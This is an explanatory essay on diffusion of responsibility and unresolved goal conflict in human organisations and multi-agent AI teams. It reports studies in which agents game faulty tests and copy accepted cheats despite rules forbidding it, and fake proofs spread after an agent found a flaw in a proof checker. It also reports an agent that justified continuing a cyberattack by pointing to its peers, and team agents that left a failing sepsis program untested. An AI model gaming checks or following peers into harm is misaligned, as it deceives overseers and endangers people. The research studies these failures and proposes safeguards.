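The problem in these teams may be what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant have what sounded like a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

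The person in trouble may still get help, because a larger group has more people who might act. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, at least one would go 84% of the time, about as often as a lone listener does.

Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the sepsis task and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it was failing patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, each of these happened less often in a team than with a single agent, even though any of the team's nine agents could have done it.

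Testing, discovering and fixing seem to explain most of the gap in the sepsis task. Across all five models, the single agent's score was 24 points higher than the team's, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these behaviours. This is a correlation, so something else may have affected both the behaviours and the scores. In the news task, the same behaviours explained 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance.

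Agents may also have different reasons from people for not stepping in. A bystander may be afraid of looking foolish, whereas a coding agent may only be doing the sub-task it was given. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its assignment can cause other harm. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem with authority, in which an orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, and the sub-agents control the work but lack the wider context.

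Asking agents whether they feel responsible may not reveal much about how they will act. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that what agents in pairs said about responsibility had little connection with how they compromised.

### The night before the Challenger launch

In human organisations, too, a warning can fail to reach the person who makes the decision. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints properly. The forecast was far below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature at any previous launch. In a conference call, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the engineers' evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers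 and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' advice. Marshall's managers had treated the O-rings as a problem to settle at their own level. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. Like the senior officials, the communications director in Shen and colleagues' consultancy did not hear from everyone who objected.

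Thiokol also had a valuable contract to protect, so good faith does not fully explain what happened. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly broken the rules. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time the engineers and managers had judged the damage acceptable. Each judgement made the next one easier, a process Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*.

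### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also take a group's acceptance of something as permission to do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, though most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

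When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent had the rule against cheating in its own instructions, so in this case dividing the work had not removed the rule.

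Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code still cheated. An agent can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, but not from honest code.

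Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the following rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent warned its team, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. In a test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

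The results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference between models may depend on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, largely because their instructions said that code passing the tests would be accepted.

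Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but fresh agents working from their notes were only slightly more likely to. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside experiments, in which an agent justified continuing a cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

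### Who should be responsible for a shared duty?

A company can write the duty into everyone's instructions, make one specialist responsible for it, or give someone the right to stop the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested versions of the first two. In one, the project manager wrote a document about the safety of the whole system and gave it to every coder. In another, the project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

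| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document and the safety lead worked best together, probably because they help in different ways. In the sepsis task, teams with a lead were more likely to test the finished program and fix the problems they found. The document seems to have made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it didn't make this testing and fixing more likely. The gains from the lead in the news task and from the group chat in the sepsis task are small enough to be due to chance.

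Reviews were less effective. Srinivasan and colleagues tried six kinds, three of which told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and none reliably closed the gap. Shen and colleagues also report that simple reviews did not close it. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety didn't work, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all of them responsible, as Darley and Latané's experiment would suggest.

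There is less evidence about the right to stop the work. Srinivasan and colleagues gave some consultancy teams an ethics lead who was outside the usual chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the lead's authority and how much from having someone whose job was to think about ethics.

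Letting specialists stop only their own work probably isn't enough. All of Vaid's agents could abort their task. When one did so and left a note in the shared file, 78 of 84 teammates still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. In a Google DeepMind experiment described by tbreak, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake proofs spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes, while other agents audited them and filed complaints. According to Vaid, the agents who complained had no tools to stop the spread.

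NASA's experience also suggests that responsibility needs to come with authority. After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a new safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety organisation still lacked the independence and authority it needed.

It may be easier to give an AI agent this kind of power. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a well-designed structure can make a group reliable even if its members aren't, and that AI systems can separate duties by controlling who has access to what. For instance, a designer could make it technically impossible to release a program without the safety lead's approval. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

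A safety lead is also a specialist, and may give too much weight to safety. In the sepsis task, such a lead could get a perfect score by treating every patient and ignoring the budget. If the company makes someone responsible for its promise about private messages, that person will sometimes want to keep data that the research lead thinks is harmless out of a training run. The four leads will then have another colleague to disagree with, but someone will be arguing for the customers.

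## How do organisations act while a conflict stays unresolved?

The leads may never agree on how much a better model next year is worth compared with revenue this quarter, but the company can still operate. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that organisations normally operate with inconsistent goals, which they called the *quasi-resolution of conflict*.

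### Cyert and March's account

Cyert and March began with the claim that only people have goals, not organisations. A company is a coalition whose members want different things, and its official goals are demands that enough of them have accepted for now. *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023), a review of research in this tradition, quotes Cyert and March's view that "except at the operational level, there is no internal consensus". All four leads want the company to prosper, but that shared goal doesn't determine how many chips should go to training.

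The company keeps working partly because each department solves only its own part of the problem, which Cyert and March called *local rationality*. Once research has its chips, the research lead can choose the experiments without the other leads' agreement.

It also helps that people will usually settle for a target that is good enough. Suppose the leads have the following ideals and minimums for next quarter.

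| Use of the chips | Ideal | Acceptable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Training (research) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Serving customers (product) | 700 | 250 |
| Reserve (finance) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Spares (infrastructure) | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 3,000 | 900 |

The company's 1,000 chips cover the minimums but fall far short of meeting all the ideals, so nobody has had to decide whether training matters more than customers.

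The other 100 chips are *organisational slack*, resources beyond what the company needs to keep everyone cooperating. If demand grows and product needs 330 chips instead of 250, the company can supply the extra 80 without taking any from the other departments. Cyert and March thought that slack builds up in good times without firms planning it, and serves as an emergency reserve in bad times.

If the minimums rise above 1,000, the company can still deal with its goals in turn, which Cyert and March called *sequential attention*. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe a firm that is under pressure to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers, and does first one and then the other. Often a problem determines which goal comes next. A missed revenue target makes the launch the priority, and an outage makes spares the priority. The company never has to state how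 much of one goal it would give up for another.

### Conflicts nobody has noticed

Two departments can be in conflict before either knows it. *Organizational Conflict* (Pondy, 1967) divides a conflict into five stages. Suppose the research department has scheduled a November training run on the same 200 chips that the product department plans to use for a launch. The conflict is *latent* while nobody has compared the schedules. It is *perceived* once somebody notices the overlap, and *felt* if the leads become tense or hostile about it. It becomes *manifest* when one lead knowingly gets in the other's way. If the training run continues into launch week, the conflict is manifest only if the research lead knows about the launch, even if the lead's only aim is to finish the run. The last stage is the *aftermath*, which affects how the next conflict begins.

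Conflicts don't always pass through every stage. Organisations have more conflicts than they have time for, and Pondy thought they mostly attend to the ones with a quick, routine solution. The four leads might spend every meeting on next week's allocation because they have a procedure for it, and never discuss whether the company should put research or products first. Pondy suggested that an organisation often needs a separate unit for conflicts that have no routine solution.

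A buffer can keep a conflict latent for a long time. A stock of finished goods, for example, lets sales and production work without coordinating exactly. But if people merely suppress a conflict, it may return in a more serious form, along with other grievances they had kept quiet about. The conflicting design decisions on Boeing's 767 freighter were also latent, and they became more expensive to fix the longer they went unnoticed.

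### What happens if everyone pursues every goal?

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, used computer simulations to test whether organisations do better by ignoring some of their goals. Their simulated organisation has four departments, makes 24 yes-or-no decisions and has between one and eight goals. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to every goal, and a goal's score is the average of these contributions. In each of 250 periods, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if it helps without lowering any goal's score. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 250 times.

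The organisation's average score rose from about 0.5 to 0.66 with one goal and to 0.58 with two. With eight goals, it did not improve.

In the simplest version, where decisions don't affect one another, a short calculation gives almost the same results. A change is as likely to hurt a goal as to help it, so with G unrelated goals it has a (½)ᴳ chance of helping them all. A change that does so raises the decision's contribution to each goal by one third on average. The expected final score is therefore

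0.5 + ⅓ × (½)ᴳ

or 0.667 with one goal, 0.583 with two and 0.501 with eight. With eight goals, only one change in 256 is acceptable on average, and the organisation has just 24 decisions to change. A company could freeze in the same way if every lead could veto any plan that made their own results slightly worse.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then made the decisions depend on one another and tried three ways of narrowing attention. The whole organisation could pursue one goal throughout, each department could have its own goals, or everyone could pursue one goal at a time and switch at regular intervals. They still based the final score on all the goals.

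All three methods did better than pursuing every goal at once, and with four goals they worked about equally well. With eight, giving departments different goals worked best, because every goal then had at least one department working on it. The advantage was smaller when departments depended heavily on one another, but the result supports the kind of differentiation Lawrence and Lorsch saw in the plastics firms. Taking goals in turn did better than sticking to one when progress on one goal tended to hurt the others.

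The freeze depends on the assumption that managers can't combine the goals into a single score. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend this assumption with evidence that people are bad at combining goals this way, and acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial without the assumption. In the simplest version with eight goals, a manager who could average all eight would reach about 0.56, while one who pursued a single goal would reach 0.52. The simulated managers were also stricter than those in Cyert and March's account, who would let one goal slip a little as long as it stayed above its minimum.

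Having many goals also seems to hinder real firms. Gaba and Joseph describe a study by Obloj and Sengul (2020) in which the more other goals a firm pursued, the less likely it was to improve on a given goal. This was true of goals for market share, costs and exports, but not of goals for revenue and profit margins. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, the effect is weaker in firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay, and stronger in firms that rely on information technology to coordinate.

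### Do firms take their goals in turn?

Greve (2008) found that insurance companies turned their attention to growth once they had met their profit goals, as Cyert and March's theory predicts. By the same logic, an airline short of profit would concentrate on profit and leave safety for later.

Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines change their fleets after accidents. Replacing a distrusted aircraft model is expensive because the airline may have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. The study combined records of aircraft sales and purchases with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among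 airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve argue that managers of an airline in financial trouble worry about its survival, which another accident could threaten, so low profits make them respond more strongly to a safety problem. On this account, managers consider safety and profit together and give priority to whichever matters more for survival. Weak airlines may also sell aircraft for other reasons, since an accident could leave them short of cash. Selling aircraft after an accident does not make an airline safe overall, and INSEAD Knowledge notes that airlines' safety records tend to get worse when profits are low.

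A study of accidents themselves is closer to Cyert and March's account. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined records from all large US commercial airlines operating between 1990 and 2007, according to Dawn (2015). Accidents were more frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets than when they were well above or below them. Madsen suggests that managers near a target unconsciously give less attention to safety. That would make sense if one more saving could help them reach it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* stresses how safe airlines already are, so the pattern concerns differences in a very small risk.

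Neither study observed managers disagreeing. Gaba and Joseph point out that researchers in this field usually infer conflict from the situation instead of measuring it. So when a firm shifts its focus from profit to growth, the data can't show whether the shift prevented an argument or followed one.

At Motorola, head office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, while an older division saw it as a threat. Joseph and Wilson (2018) found that separating the two divisions turned a destructive conflict into useful competition and let the older division concentrate on neglected parts of its own technology. Salvato and Rerup (2018) studied a firm that wanted its new products to be both well designed and efficient to make. New routines let its developers sometimes focus on one goal with less contention, and the work could proceed.

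Separating the parties to a conflict works less well when their tasks can't be separated. Motorola's divisions could each develop their own technology, but the four leads would have to share one cluster even if they never met.

### The costs of leaving a conflict open

A company that pursues conflicting goals in turn may keep undoing its own work. If it takes two weeks to move its AI chips between training and serving customers, the company loses about 15% of the chips' time by switching every quarter, compared with about 4% by switching once a year. A training run that needs two quarters may never finish if the company switches every quarter.

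Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations imposed no penalty for switching goals, but the organisation's overall score still fell sharply when it switched, because progress on the new goal destroyed progress on the old one. With eight goals, each had only 32 periods, too few for much improvement. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that switching goals rapidly does more harm than good.

The Japanese machinery maker Komatsu changed its goals slowly, giving each one years to produce results. It concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad. It returned to costs in the late 1970s and widened its product range in the early 1980s.

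Slack has a more obvious cost. At $6,000 per chip, as in the earlier example, 100 spare chips cost $600,000 a quarter. This may be cheaper than a month of arguments among senior people, but many economists regard slack as waste. Nohria and Gulati (1996) found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. Gaba and Joseph add that the theory doesn't explain when a firm will use slack to avoid conflict and when it will use it to try something new. Slack also tends to come from good results, so a company may run out of it when its leads have the most to disagree about.

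Some goals can't be set aside while an organisation pursues others. The company can't make up for breaking its promise about private messages this quarter by keeping it next quarter. Madsen's results suggest that safety is similar, since an accident can happen while managers are focused on profit. Such goals should limit every decision, including those made in pursuit of other goals.

But too many limits could bring back the freeze seen in the simulations. Like vetoes, limits do the least damage when they rule out only plans that exceed a stated threshold.

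### Objecting and then carrying out the decision

The product lead can argue against the training run before the company decides, then help carry it out if the company chooses it, while still believing that the launch was the better plan. Amazon calls this "disagree and commit" and includes it in its leadership principles. A boss can also commit to a subordinate's plan. In a 2017 letter to shareholders, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that he had told a team his doubts about a production it wanted to make for Amazon Studios, and approved it when the team still wanted to go ahead.

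For this to work, the objector needs a real hearing while the decision is still open, and everyone needs to know who decides. It also helps to write down what would justify reopening the decision. The product lead might predict that the run will miss its June deadline, and ask the company to reconsider if it is less than half finished by the end of April. The lead then has a reason to stop arguing until then, and the company will find out whose forecast was better. Writing down such a condition is more useful when people disagree about what will happen than when they disagree about how much weight to give each goal.

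Some evidence suggests that it helps to hear people's views before deciding. In an experiment with management teams, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that members were more committed to a decision when the leader had shown consideration for their views. Eisenhardt's faster teams also let everyone argue before one executive decided, though they differed from the slower teams in other ways.

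Someone who objects to a plan may still doubt it after being heard, and in Van den Steen's model people work less hard on a plan they doubt. A company that relies on its product lead's enthusiasm may therefore do better to choose a plan the lead believes in.

Commitment to a decision should also have limits. Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch, and their managers overruled them. A rule that the engineers must then support the decision would have made it even harder for their warning to reach senior officials. An objection about safety should go to someone who can stop the work.

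### Would this work for AI agents?

An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one can't hold a grudge, so it should avoid some of the aftermath that Pondy describes. But it won't remember that the product team gave up its chips last quarter in return for priority this quarter. If the system takes goals in turn, somebody has to track whose turn it is. Even when the problem included earlier decisions, the models in CEO-Bench handled those decisions less well than they handled hard limits.

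A designer can give the orchestrator a permanent record of each decision, the objections to it, any promises made to the losing side and the conditions for reopening it. The record should include each agent's position before the discussion as well as the final agreement. Agents can settle a dispute in seconds, and Pappu and colleagues' teams often did so by compromising. If the record shows only that everyone agreed on 650 chips, the orchestrator can't tell whether the agents changed their minds or stopped objecting. The conflict may then be latent again, and the next group will have to rediscover it.

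Fast agents could reverse decisions much more often than people do. If one agent optimises inventory and another optimises cash, they could order and cancel the same goods several times a day. A minimum period between changes would prevent this, with an exception for emergencies such as a breached safety limit.

The freeze in the simulations applies quite directly to AI systems, since Ethiraj and Levinthal's managers were simple programs. If every change needs approval from eight reviewing agents, very few may get through. The designer could avoid this by having the orchestrator add up the reviewers' scores, which is much easier for software than for a manager. But somebody still has to decide how much each score counts. If the company's leaders have never agreed on that, they can give the orchestrator a minimum for each goal and an order of priority, which is roughly how Cyert and March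 thought companies already handled conflicting goals.
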